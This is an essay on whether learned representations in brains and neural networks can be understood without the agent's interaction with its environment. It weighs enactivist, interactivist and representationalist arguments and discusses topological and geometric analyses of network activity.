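# Whether learned representations can be understood apart from an agent's interaction with its environment

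## The question and the concepts it needs

Learned representations are the internal states that a brain or an artificial neural network acquires through learning and uses to produce its outputs. Researchers who record these states often find that they form a shape, such as a set of clusters, a curve or a ring. Neuroscientists, machine-learning researchers and philosophers disagree about how much such a shape explains by itself. Some think one can understand it from the system and its data alone. Others think one must also consider what the system does, because an animal's or a robot's actions change its surroundings and so determine what it senses next.

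Hawes and Nolan (2026) give a simple case in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*. An artificial agent moves along a simulated track 200 units long, and at each step it can go or stop. It earns a reward by stopping in a short zone near the middle. On half the trials no signal marks the zone, so the agent has to track its position by adding up its speed over time. When it reaches the far end, the simulation returns it to the start, so the track is in effect a circle. The agent's decisions come from a recurrent neural network, a set of simple units that pass activity to one another from one moment to the next. Over training, the network's activity settled into a loop whose points matched places on the track.

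The loop explains some of the agent's behaviour without reference to the walking that produced the data. When Hawes and Nolan held the activity at a point on the loop that matched the reward zone, the agent stopped all along the track, and when they held it at a point that matched somewhere far from the zone, the agent did not stop at all. But the loop does not explain how the agent copes with speeds it never met in training. That depended on many weak patterns of connection between units, which corrected the position estimate after each change of speed and do not show up in the loop. Since these connections are inside the network, this is a reason to describe more of the network than the loop, but not a reason to look outside the network. However, without a record of where the agent was, nobody could tell that the loop represents a track rather than time or heading.

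### Internal states and their shapes

Neuroscientists use "representation" to mean a systematic relationship between features of the world and the activity of neurons (Poldrack, 2020, *The physics of representation*). In machine learning, the word has more to do with format. A photograph of a cat starts as a grid of grey levels, which is a good format for computing average brightness but a poor one for finding the cat. A network trained to find cats turns the grid into more useful formats, perhaps a map of edges and then a map of where a cat is likely to be.

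If a network has three units, its activity at any moment is three numbers, which fix a point in ordinary space. Likewise, the activity of a network with 1,600 units is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, called its activation space. Recording the network for a while gives a cloud of points. Researchers often study this cloud with principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which the points spread out most. Hawes and Nolan saw their loop in the first two of these directions.

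The geometry of a representation consists of the distances, angles and directions among these points. It depends partly on the researcher because, as Poldrack concedes, there is no single correct space in which to compare patterns of activity. Topology is coarser and includes only the features that survive stretching and bending, so a circle is equivalent to a squashed oval but not to a line segment. Betti numbers count these features, with b₀ for connected pieces, b₁ for loops and b₂ for enclosed hollows. *Topological Data Analysis of Neural Network Layer Representations* (2022) gives the standard examples. A circle has one piece and one loop. A sphere has one piece, no loops and one hollow. A torus, the surface of a doughnut, has one piece, two loops (one around the tube and one around the central hole) and one hollow.

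Recorded activity, though, is a finite set of points, which strictly speaking has no loops. The usual remedy, which *Topological exploration of artificial neuronal network dynamics* (2018) describes, is to count features at many scales and see which ones last. Suppose one places seven points evenly on a circle of radius 1, joins every pair closer than some threshold, and fills in the triangle wherever three points are all joined. Below a threshold of about 0.87 there are seven pieces and no loop. Between 0.87 and 1.95 there is one piece with one loop. Above 1.95 every point is joined to every other and the loop disappears. The loop lasts over a wide range of thresholds, so one would report a ring.

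In language models, the activations for the days of the week sit around a circle in calendar order. A count of loops would be the same whether the model has a continuous ring or seven separate states. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved a model's activations around this circle in equal steps and found that its output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Neither times of day nor uncertainty about the day filled the gaps between days. They concluded that the model has something closer to seven separate states than a continuous ring.

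To test whether a network's activity carries a quantity, researchers fit a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations. They choose the weights so that the sum matches the quantity on recorded examples, then score the probe on examples they held back. A high score means that the information is present in a simple form, but the network may not use it. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B represents months in a circle, yet works out which month comes six months after August by ordinary base-10 addition. To show that a network uses a structure, researchers have to intervene, for example by holding the activity at a chosen point and watching what the agent does.

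### Acting and its consequences

The vocabulary for action comes from control theory and reinforcement learning, and Zhu (2026) sets it out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. At time t, an agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ. Its policy, π, is a rule that gives each action a probability based on the history hₜ, which is everything the agent has observed and done so far. The action changes the environment, which then yields the next observation. This cycle is called the feedback loop, and one turn of it (an observation, an action and the next observation) is called a transition.

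For a fixed task, the probability of a whole history is a product over time steps:

p(history) = p(o₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) × p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

The π terms belong to the agent and the p terms to the environment. When we record a network while it acts, we record its responses to histories drawn from this product. If an experimenter forces different moves, the histories change, and the cloud of points can change shape even though every connection in the network stays the same. If the agent is confined to the first half of the track, the points might well form an arc instead of a closed ring.

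Observations often leave the state of the environment uncertain. Suppose a mouse is in one of two boxes that look alike. The floor creaks on three steps out of four in box A and on one step out of four in box B. Before the first step, an ideal observer gives each box a probability of 0.5. After one creak the probability of box A is 0.75, and after two it is 0.9. This changing distribution over hidden states is called the belief state, and it summarises everything in the past that is relevant to predicting the future. Each belief state is a list of numbers and can be plotted as a point in space, so the belief states that can arise in a given environment form a shape. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (*Beliefs in feedback*, 2026) looked for such shapes in transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They trained transformers to predict the joint behaviour of two simulated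 agents that respond to each other. A linear probe then recovered the belief state for each agent with an R² of at least 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit.

A world model here means an internal model that predicts what the environment will do, usually given an action. In the notation above, it estimates p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ). Zhu uses the term more broadly, for any learned representation that captures an environment's structure, state or dynamics. A static street map fits Zhu's definition, but it fits the narrower one only if the system can use it to predict where a turn leads.

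### Three questions that come apart

Asking whether one can understand a representation "apart from interaction" runs several questions together.

The measurement question is whether one can describe the structure from stored activations or weights alone. This is possible for at least some brain circuits. Rubin, Sheintuch and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements*, analysed recordings from brain regions in mice that track which way the head points. Without using the head's direction, they found that the activity formed a ring, one connected piece with one hole, both while the mice foraged and during REM sleep, when the mice were not steering by anything around them. However, they could reconstruct the direction only up to rotation and reflection. They needed the behavioural record to find out which point on the ring matched which direction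 in the room, and which way round was clockwise. *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (2026) reports that an algorithm recovered the cyclic order of seven head-direction cells from neural activity alone. But the cells were already labelled as head-direction cells, and such labels ordinarily come from comparing a cell's firing with behaviour.

A measured shape also has more than one possible source. Rubin and colleagues point out that a hole in the data may reflect a part of the arena that the animal could not cross. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) includes a similar theorem, which states that if the inputs to a recurrent network lie on a low-dimensional surface, its states do too. But the animal's path does not always determine the shape. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during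 1-D behavior* reports a torus in the activity of grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places, in mice running on a wheel with their heads fixed.

The learning question is whether the system could have learned the structure without acting. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that it could for the months, which form a circle in language models. The paper studies word embeddings, which assign each word a point according to the words that appear near it. It proves that if how often two months appear together depends only on the gap between them, the coordinates of the months are sine and cosine waves of calendar position, and the longest sine and cosine waves together give a circle. The training involves no action, so the learner need not act to learn this structure. But the people who wrote the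 text lived through the seasons, so the result does not show that the structure could arise without anyone acting.

A system generalises when it performs well in conditions that its training did not cover. The generalisation question is whether the structure, described alone, predicts behaviour when the policy, task or environment changes. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi directions through Manhattan. The transformers nearly always proposed a legal turn, but the map that the researchers reconstructed from the outputs contained impossible streets, and performance broke down under detours. The researchers concluded that the transformers had not recovered the street map.

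Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the transformer trained on random walks and reached a different conclusion about the map. From its activations they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. In the detour test, where each move had a 75% chance of being replaced by the legal move to which the model assigned the lowest probability, the model made an illegal move on 25.6% of rides. On long and unusual rides, the signal for the current intersection weakened, and signals for other intersections, stored in overlapping directions, interfered with it.

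For this transformer, the answer to both the measurement question and the learning question is yes, since a random process, not the transformer, generated the rides. For the map taken alone, the answer to the generalisation question is no. A defender of internal explanation can fairly reply that the overlap between intersections is also inside the network, and that a complete description would have included it. However, Beckmann and colleagues traced the failures by examining the network on rides where it failed, not by predicting them from the map. The structure of the mouse's ring did carry over to a new condition, since Rubin and colleagues used each cell's place on the ring during sleep to decode head direction in the waking animal. Their recordings leave the learning question open, because the mice had been turning their heads all their lives.

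### Three meanings of "interaction"

People who argue about whether interaction is necessary often mean different things by "interaction". They may mean that the training data record actions, whoever took them; that the learner produced the data by its own actions; or that the trained system keeps receiving feedback while in use.

An experiment by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, shows why the meaning of "interaction" matters. They trained agents to imitate an expert that first experiments on five variables to find out which affects which, then uses the result to push one variable as high as possible. The agents took no actions of their own during training. At test, they faced causal links absent from the training data, ran the experiments themselves, and earned close to the best possible reward. They had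 to intervene to do this, because watching was not enough. These agents learned without interaction if "interaction" means acting for themselves, but their training data contained actions, and they needed feedback to succeed.

Hawes and Nolan's agent had interaction in every sense. The taxi transformer learned from recorded moves that it did not choose, but in use it receives feedback, because each turn it produces becomes part of its next input. Language models vary by stage, so the claim that they do not interact with the world may hold only for some stages. Their training text describes a great many actions by people, developers often add reinforcement learning in which the model's own outputs generate the data, and a model that operates software tools gets a response to everything it does.

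"Passive data" here means data that the learner did not produce by its own actions, even if the data record someone else's. Zhu draws the line differently, contrasting "passive observations", such as images and videos, with trajectories that carry action labels. Inspecting the data does not always show whether they are passive. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that for any joint sequence of two signals there exist two agents whose feedback loop would produce it, so the fact that a record can be described as an interaction is no evidence that one took place.

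### Two camps

Some researchers start from the representation. Poldrack, for instance, holds that any system that behaves intelligently must have internal states that reflect the structure of the world, because there are far too many possible inputs to handle one by one. If a photograph has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible grey levels, there are more possible images than atoms in the universe. On this view, a system generalises because its internal structure matches regularities that also hold in cases it has not encountered. Topological and geometric theories of learning are attempts to identify which features of that structure matter.

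The other camp starts from the activity. The enactive account holds that cognition is an organism's skilled engagement with its environment, rather than the building of an inner picture of it. Interactivism, the view of the philosopher Mark Bickhard, keeps the word "representation" but uses it to mean the anticipation of possible interactions, whereas the first camp uses it to mean a code that stands for things. For the agent on the track, the loop matters because of what the agent can do next at each point, such as stop and collect a reward. On this view, a system should generalise as far as its ways of acting still work in the new surroundings, regardless of how accurate a map an outside observer can decode from it.

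## Philosophical arguments for and against studying representations alone

Enactivists and interactivists argue against explaining a mind or a network by its internal structure alone. Some deny that a skilled agent needs an inner picture of the world. Others accept that the structure exists but deny that it means anything by itself. The second claim leaves more room for studying representations alone, because a researcher could accept it and still measure the structure.

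### What counts as the environment

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the term "enactive" in 1991, and Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, describe the position that has grown up around it. It starts from the fact that an organism has to keep itself alive. A few features of its surroundings help or threaten it, and most make no difference. Bickhard (2016), in *Inter- and En- activism*, gives the example of a bacterium that keeps swimming while the sugar around it gets more concentrated, and stops and tumbles when the sugar gets thinner. The pond has countless other properties, but what matters to the bacterium is where there is more sugar. One can put the enactive argument like this:

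1. To say what an internal state represents, one must say which features of the surroundings it concerns.
2. An organism's needs and activities determine which features those are.
3. Therefore, one cannot say what its internal states represent without describing its needs and activities.

The second premise is true of the bacterium's history. Evolution made the bacterium sensitive to sugar because sugar keeps it alive. But the sensitivity is now in the cell, so a biologist could discover it by adding chemicals to a dish one at a time, without knowing what the bacterium needs.

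A recording from a worm supports both sides. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) discusses the activity of 109 neurons in a *C. elegans* worm that could not move. The activity traced near-closed loops, with separate regions for seven states such as going forward, reversing and turning, so the structure was present without feedback from movement. But researchers had learned which activity goes with which movement from worms that were free to move. The model that produced the map was also trained to recover those labels, so the neat separation between regions is partly a product of the method. The map also mostly represents what the worm can do, as an enactivist would expect.

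Enactivists also think that an agent's goals determine which things count as similar, and this matters more for anyone who studies the geometry of representations. Bickhard and Campbell (1996), in *Topologies of Learning and Development*, cite the psychologist Amos Tversky's finding that people who sort Austria, Sweden, Poland and Hungary put Austria with Sweden, but put it with Hungary if Norway replaces Poland. So no single distance between Austria and Sweden predicts how people will generalise from one to the other. A defender of internal explanation can reasonably reply that the distances can be measured separately for each task, but the list of tasks has to come from outside the recording.

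Rafiee and Sutton see a partial match between enactivism and reinforcement learning, because a reinforcement learner gathers its own data and adjusts to the results, but they deny that the two are equivalent. An organism's standards of success come from its need to maintain itself, whereas Hawes and Nolan chose the reward for their agent on the track, and nothing happens to that agent if it never collects one. An enactivist could say that the reward zone matters only to the experimenters. Even so, the loop formed, so the agent could acquire an internal structure that guides its behaviour without whatever it lacks by enactive standards.

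### Perception as a skill

In 2001 Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë proposed that perceiving consists in mastering sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways in which sensations change with movement. For example, objects shift right in the visual field when the eyes move left, and the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other changes when the head turns. On this view, to see a solid object is to know in practice how its appearance would change as one moved. If only a creature that moves can have this knowledge, perception cannot consist in building a picture from incoming signals.

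*Learning to perceive in the sensorimotor approach* (Di Paolo, Barandiaran and colleagues, 2014) reviews the evidence that supporters cite. People who put on goggles that invert the visual field at first see solid things as rubbery and unstable. After long practice their actions improve, and then the world begins to look normal again, though only partly and only in situations they have practised. In another set of experiments, a camera drives a grid of vibrating points on a person's back or tongue. Within days, people who control the camera begin to sense objects in front of them, while people who passively receive the same kind of input learn nothing new. A famous experiment on kittens seems to support the same view.

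These results concern how people acquire a perceptual skill. They do not show that the skill exists only while someone exercises it, and the ring of head-direction activity that Rubin and colleagues found in sleeping mice suggests that at least some of the underlying structure persists without movement. A representationalist can also accept the idea of mastery. If mastery means knowing which sensations follow which movements, then it is an estimate of p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ), a world model in the narrow sense, and researchers can look for it in the brain or the network. Rafiee and Sutton describe a stronger enactive claim, that perceiving is itself a form of acting. This would rule out the representationalist's reply, but experiments on learning are not enough to support it.

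Di Paolo and colleagues also raise a difficulty for their own side: if people can perceive only what they have mastered, it is unclear how they learn to perceive anything new. They answer that mastery comes in degrees, and borrow an account of learning from the psychologist Jean Piaget. A baby who can suck at the breast tries the same movements on a bottle and adjusts them when they do not quite fit. The movements fail altogether on a puppet, and the baby comes to treat some things as suckable and others as merely graspable. This solves the puzzle, but on this account what the baby can learn next depends heavily on its existing habits, which are part of its internal organisation.

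Rafiee and Sutton use a traffic light to argue that watching is not enough. A system trained on video may predict the light's colors correctly and still have no basis for deciding what to do when the light breaks. This is plausible for video that contains no interventions, but it does not follow for passive data in general, because Lampinen and colleagues' agents learned to experiment from records of an expert doing so. The traffic light video lacks a record of someone acting on the light, but that person need not be the learner.

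### Doing without an inner model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that robots can behave coherently with no central representation of their surroundings. Rafiee and Sutton quote his slogan, "the world is its own best model". The reasoning is that an internal model is less detailed than the world and goes out of date. An agent with sensors can consult the world whenever it needs to, so it should do that instead of storing a model. Rafiee and Sutton add the hypothesis that the world is orders of magnitude larger than any agent, in which case no model could keep up with it.

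Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio replied in 1994 that Brooks's robots do manage without representations, but that this conclusion does not extend to "representation-hungry" tasks, where the target is absent or nothing in the signal marks it out. Facchin reconstructs their argument carefully in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, although he disagrees with it. As an example of an absent target, macaques avoid fights with monkeys they have seen grooming a high-ranking female, since she tends to support her groomers, and they keep avoiding them long after the grooming has stopped. As an example of the second kind of task, the pope's ring and robes look nothing alike, so responding to them as his belongings requires grouping very different inputs together. Clark and Toribio claim only that nobody has yet explained such behaviour without representations, not that it strictly requires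 them.

Facchin answers that the challenge falsely presupposes that agents' surroundings usually lack the information they need. A shopper buying coffee for tomorrow, for example, might rely on a list, the signs over the aisles and the packets on the shelf. He adds that this shows only that the challenge gives no reason to believe in representations, not that they do not exist.

Hawes and Nolan's agent is a useful test because it faces both situations. When a signal marks the reward zone, the agent could in principle wait for it. On unmarked trials it has to rely on its internal loop, and their intervention showed that this loop controls where it stops. So Brooks's conclusion fails for this agent on those trials, even if helpful signals are common elsewhere. If its assumptions hold, a theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain world models would extend this reply well beyond one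 task.

### The frog and the fly

Interactivists have an objection that would apply even to a perfect inner map. When a frog sees a fly, some activity in its brain detects the fly, and the frog may flick out its tongue. On the usual account, this activity represents the fly because flies reliably cause it. Bickhard and Campbell argue that such accounts are circular:

1. Correspondence alone is not representation. Smoke corresponds to fire, and water trickling from a snowbank corresponds to sunshine, but neither represents anything.
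2. For the activity to represent a fly for the frog, something must specify for the frog what is at the other end of the correspondence.
3. The frog has no access to what is at the other end except through such activity.
4. Therefore, the frog would already need a representation of the fly before the activity could become one.

A neuroscientist can match a frog's neural activity to flies because she has access to both, which the frog does not. Morse code works because its users already know which letters the dots and dashes stand for. If the brain used a code in that sense, it would need an inner reader, whose understanding would require another reader, and so on without end.

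Bickhard and Campbell propose that the activity indicates the frog can flick its tongue and eat. This indication is more than a reflex, because a frog about to strike will jump into the water instead if a bird's shadow passes over. The indication can be wrong, and the frog can find this out by flicking its tongue and getting no food.

The argument against codes is weakest at its second premise, that something must specify the fly for the frog. Bickhard and Campbell concede that an indication of possible eating has conditions under which it is true, although the frog has no information about what those conditions are. A defender of codes can say the same about flies: the activity is correct only when a fly is there, even if nothing in the frog specifies this. Bickhard and Campbell would answer that the frog can detect a failed meal but can never compare its brain activity with a fly. That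 difference is real, but the argument now depends on the claim that a system must be able to detect its own errors, which a defender of codes has no obvious reason to grant.

### Anticipations as numbers

Reinforcement learning can make "an indication that eating is possible" precise enough to measure. Rafiee and Sutton list several frameworks that let an agent anticipate how its observations will change with its actions. In one of them, predictive state representations, the agent's state is a list of probabilities for what it would observe if it took certain actions.

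Take again the mouse that has to work out from creaks whether it is in box A (three creaks in four steps) or box B (one in four). Instead of the probability of box A, which two creaks raise from 0.5 to 0.9, one can equally well track the probability that the next step will creak, which goes from 0.5 to 0.625 to 0.7. If p is the probability of box A and q is the probability of a creak, then

q = 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

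Each number is a linear function of the other, so a linear probe that recovers one recovers the other equally well. A high probe score therefore cannot show whether the mouse's brain encodes the box or anticipates the result of a step.

The two can still generalise differently. Suppose someone swaps the floors overnight while the mouse is 90% sure that it is in box A. The true probability of a creak, given what the mouse knows about its location, falls from 0.7 to 0.3. A mouse that stores its location separately from its knowledge of the floors needs to revise only its knowledge of the floors, while a mouse that stores only the expectation of a creak has to relearn that expectation.

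The loop in Hawes and Nolan's agent could equally be read as action-oriented, as an anticipation of how far the agent must travel before stopping is rewarded. It is more than a code for the next action, which would need only two states, "go" and "stop", because it separates many places where the agent does the same thing. Reinforcement learning thus makes the interactivist's proposal measurable, and in doing so turns it into a claim about internal structure.

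### The disjunction problem

Correlation alone cannot establish what an internal state represents. Suppose a state occurs when an animal sees a dog and occasionally when it sees a horse in poor light. The state could represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it could represent dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light and always be right. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies it to neural networks. Correlation cannot show which description is correct, because the state correlates perfectly with the wider category. It also cannot show whether the state represents the dog or the pattern of light the dog reflects.

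Comparing networks does not show whether they represent their inputs correctly. A common method gives two networks the same inputs and checks whether they treat the same pairs as similar. Both networks might put dogs near wolves and far from trucks, and both might put dimly lit horses among the dogs. They would agree almost perfectly whether they were mistaking the horses for dogs or correctly representing a wider category that includes both. Landau and Keren conclude that such agreement is not enough to support the Platonic representation hypothesis, according to which models converge because they approximate one underlying reality.

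Many philosophers hold teleosemantic theories, on which a state represents whatever evolution or learning has given it the function of indicating. If a horse triggers a state that an animal has because it helped with dogs, the state misrepresents the horse as a dog. A drawback of these theories is that they make meaning depend on history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact duplicate of a person. This "Swampman" has no history, so on a classical teleosemantic view its states represent nothing, even though its internal organisation is the same as the person's. Nicholas Shea accepts this for Swampman's first moments, but holds that its states gain content as it interacts with its environment, gets feedback and settles into successful habits.

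Training can supply the history that teleosemantics requires. But two networks could have identical weights, one through training and the other by chance. Every measurement of their activations would match, yet a teleosemanticist would say that, at first, only the trained network represents anything. Landau and Keren draw the practical lesson that researchers should ask which later parts of a network use an activation and how it contributes to success or failure on a task. Most of that work examines the inside of the network, although the task determines what counts as success.

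### Maps that guide action

The frog's fly detector is easy to criticize because it is a single state with a typical cause. Structural accounts take maps as their model instead. A dot on a map means little alone, but its relations to the other dots mirror the relations among towns. On this view, an internal state gets its meaning from its place in a larger structure, and no inner reader has to know in advance what it stands for.

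Shared structure narrows down what a map could be about, but often not to one thing. A ring fits a circular track, the hours on a clock and the directions of the compass. Piccinini (2022), in *Situated Neural Representations*, accordingly asks for more than a matching structure. In his definition, a structural representation is a system that has the function of

- partially preserving the structure of its target,
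- becoming active in response to signals from the target,
- guiding behaviour towards the target, and
- continuing to do so when those signals are absent.

The loop in Hawes and Nolan's agent does well on these conditions. Neighbouring points on the loop match neighbouring places, the agent's speed updates the loop, the loop controls where the agent stops, and it works when nothing marks the zone. But two of the conditions concern signals from the target and behaviour towards it, so nobody could establish from stored activations alone that they are met. The structural reply to interactivism therefore succeeds by including some interaction in its conditions.

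Piccinini goes further and rejects the choice between the camps. In an ordinary computer, a programmer makes sure that the operations fit the meanings, so that "there is a dog" leads to "there is a barking animal" and not to "there is a meowing animal". Because a brain has no programmer, he argues, the meanings of its states and the operations on them must arise together from one learning process, which needs constant feedback about the effects of the animal's own movements. On this account, brains contain representations, but only because they interact with the world.

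For Piccinini, a system misrepresents when it uses a representation that predicts worse than another one available to it. Suppose an animal takes a horse for a cow on a dark night. Its cow representation predicts a moo and a certain shape at close range. When the animal gets nearer, these predictions fail and a horse representation does better. This account gives a clear answer to the disjunction problem, but it has the odd consequence that an animal with no horse representation, which takes every horse for a cow, might not be misrepresenting anything. The example also gives little support to the claim that the animal must act, since it could stand still and wait for the moo, and a system that learned from film could compare its predictions with the soundtrack.

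Movement matters more when Piccinini explains why a state represents the horse and not the light it reflects. As an animal walks around a horse, the light at its eyes changes constantly while the horse stays much the same, so a system that predicts well has to pick out what stays constant. Piccinini allows that some representations may be innate, if evolution and development built them by a process sufficiently like learning from interaction. Grid cells may be an example. Pezzulo and colleagues report that grid-cell activity can precede any experience of navigation, and suggest that action then aligns a largely ready-made system with the world. If so, the animal's own interaction explains what its grid-cell map refers to better than it explains the map's structure.

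Piccinini thinks it does not matter whether one labels the content of the frog's representation "fly", "small dark moving thing" or "food", as long as the labels pick out the same things where frogs live. That is reasonable for a frog in its pond. But when someone in a laboratory rolls pellets past the frog, the labels no longer pick out the same things, and whether the frog is making a mistake depends on which label one uses.

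### Learning from error, and a topology of skills

Bickhard and Campbell also argue that a system without interaction could not learn at all. They reason that a system should change only when something has gone wrong, and that it can find this out only by producing an output and then receiving an input it was not prepared for. They conclude that a system can learn only expectations about how its interactions will go.

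Networks trained to predict text seem to be a clear counterexample. Training compares the network's prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, but the prediction never affects the text. The taxi transformer learned to identify almost every intersection in Manhattan in this way, from rides it did not choose. Two footnotes in Bickhard and Campbell's paper suggest replies. One is that a passive system only selects among responses that its designer built in, but a designer also fixes the learning rule of most reinforcement learners. The other is that if one part of a system makes guesses and another part checks them, the first part has an output after all. This preserves the argument by redefining "output" so that it no longer means an effect on the environment. Any system that checks its predictions would then count as interacting.

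Bickhard and Campbell's positive proposal survives this objection, and it does not belong to only one camp. A learner with a new problem needs to find old problems that are close to it and try solutions close to the old ones. This kind of closeness is a topology, in the general mathematical sense of a structure that defines which things are near one another. AI researchers in the 1990s usually measured closeness by counting shared features, which a programmer had to choose in advance. Bickhard and Campbell derive it from what the system does. They hold that a brain sets up each way of working afresh when it needs it, rather than retrieving finished skills from a store. They call this process microgenesis. Two skills are near each other if setting them up involves much of the same process.

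For example, if saying one word does part of the preparation for saying another, the second word comes to mind easily. People would then associate the two words without any stored link between them. Likewise, a saxophonist who picks up a clarinet would start from whatever breathing and fingering the two instruments share. The learner generalises because its attempts at a new problem start from processes that worked on a similar one.

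This differs from counting the loops in a cloud of activity because the points of the space are possible ways of working. The proposal is still a sketch, and Bickhard and Campbell don't explain how trial and error would act on microgenesis. Their objection to features chosen in advance applies less to modern networks, which learn their own. They derive their topology from interaction, but overlap between processes is internal to a system, so a researcher could estimate it by checking which parts of a network two tasks share.

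### Which question each argument bears on

None of these arguments rules out measuring the structure of representations. Bickhard and Campbell accept that an observer can match a frog's brain activity to flies, and Brooks's argument implies at most that some agents contain little worth measuring. The argument about codes and the disjunction problem concern the next step, which is saying what a measured structure is about. Under both structural and teleosemantic accounts, that step requires facts about use or history that stored activations do not contain.

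According to O'Regan and Noë's theory, the argument from error and Piccinini's account, acting is necessary for learning. All three are more convincing about animals, which do learn by moving, than about every possible learner. Learning from data that record someone else's actions is hard for all three to explain.

The enactive argument about relevance, the topology of skills and the structural reply bear most directly on generalisation. Suppose someone swapped the "go" and "stop" controls of Hawes and Nolan's agent. The map of the track would still be accurate, but the old ways of acting would fail. If the agent recovered quickly and its loop stayed intact, that would favour the structural account. If it had to relearn the track almost from the beginning, the loop was probably tied to its old actions.

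## Theories that explain learning by topology and geometry

Some researchers try to explain how a network learns and generalises using the topology and geometry of its representations or weights. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, is optimistic about this approach in *the world inside neural networks*. It expects that understanding how a model divides up the world will give a far deeper understanding of its algorithms and the behaviour they produce. Topological theories follow the shape of the data as a network transforms it layer by layer, while singular learning theory measures the shape of the set of weights that fit the data well. Both assume a fixed source of data, which suits a network that sorts photographs better than it suits an agent, whose actions partly determine what it observes next.

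### The manifold hypothesis

A 28 × 28 pixel image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and almost every point in that space looks like static. Handwritten zeros take up a tiny part of it, and small changes of slant, width and thickness lead from one zero to another. The manifold hypothesis is that real data generally lie near manifolds with far fewer dimensions than the space around them. A manifold is a space that looks flat close to any of its points, as the surface of the Earth does.

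The hypothesis would help explain how networks can generalise. With examples spaced 0.1 apart, it takes about 10 to cover a line of length 1, about 1,000 to fill a cube with sides of that length, and about 10⁷⁸⁴ to fill a 784-dimensional cube. No training set is that large, but if zeros vary in only a few ways, a new zero will probably lie close to a training example.

It is hard to check whether data have this form, because manifold-learning algorithms fit a smooth surface to any data they receive. Their output is therefore weak evidence that the data lie on such a surface. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) develops a formal test. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) applies a more practical test to the points that language models assign to words and pieces of words, and reports that these points fail it. Several manifolds may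 fit real data better than one, a possibility that *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018) considers. Theories that require a single smooth surface therefore rest on a doubtful assumption, at least for language.

As on the simulated track, the shape depends on where the agent goes. A robot that turns on the spot records images that vary along a closed loop, but if it also moves around the room, the images vary along two more dimensions.

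### Topology from layer to layer

Olah's blog post *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014) explored networks small enough to draw, and helped popularise the idea that a network untangles its data. Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim's *Topology of deep neural networks* (2020) measured this using three data sets built to have a known topology. Each has two classes for a network to tell apart. In the simplest, one class fills nine discs and the other fills the area around them, so the first class has nine pieces (b₀ = 9) and the second has nine holes (b₁ = 9). The second data set consists of nine pairs of interlocked rings, and the third of nine sets of nested spheres.

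The researchers trained at least 30 networks for each combination of data set and architecture, until each network classified its whole training set correctly and made almost no errors on new points. They then passed the points of one class through the network and counted pieces, loops and hollows after every layer. Layers stretch some regions and shrink others, which makes ordinary distances hard to compare between layers, so they linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the distance between two points by the number of links between them. They chose a scale that gave the correct counts for the input data and used it for every layer.

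By the output layer, each class had nearly always become one piece with no holes. The Betti numbers fell fastest in networks that used ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero, and slowest in those that used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. Naitzat and colleagues attribute this difference to ReLU sending many inputs to the same point, which can merge pieces and close holes. Tanh never sends two different numbers to the same value, except when a computer rounds them. Shallow networks did most of the simplifying in their last layers, and the loops in the interlocked rings survived longest.

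The results for real images are less clear. For handwritten zeros, at the finest scale tested, the sum of the Betti numbers fell from 525 at the input to 1 by the sixth layer of a ReLU network. But at the coarsest scale, the same set of images already formed a single piece with no holes at the input. The true topology of real images is not known, so researchers cannot use it to calibrate the scale, and the amount of simplification they measure depends on the scale they pick. *Neural Persistence* (2018) had already described Betti numbers as too coarse and unstable for real data.

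In *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, Beshkov (2025) argues that even the results on artificial data probably reflected geometry rather than topology. If a network bends a line until its ends nearly touch, the usual method detects a loop, although the network has not joined the ends. Beshkov's alternative relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into regions and applies a single linear map within each. The topology of the data can change only where the network sends different inputs to the same point. Beshkov computed which inputs these were, glued them together in the original data and counted the holes in the result.

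On smaller samples from the same three data sets, the usual method reproduced the rapid fall in Betti numbers, but the gluing method showed a much more gradual one. The true fall may be faster than the gluing method suggests, because Beshkov checked only regions that contained data points and so could have missed places where the network glues inputs together. The comparison does show that a count of holes depends on distances as well as topology.

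Simplification also depends on the task. In *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks*, Shaw, Li and colleagues (2026) studied networks that can run backwards, from a class label to an example of that class. On the data set with nine discs, these networks merged the discs 3.6 layers later on average than ordinary networks of the same shape. Architectures that merged them later tended to reconstruct examples with less error (a correlation of −0.58 between merging depth and error). In modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, the correct answers form a circle. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reports that networks trained on this task end with a circle or a disc, so a loop can remain when the task requires it.

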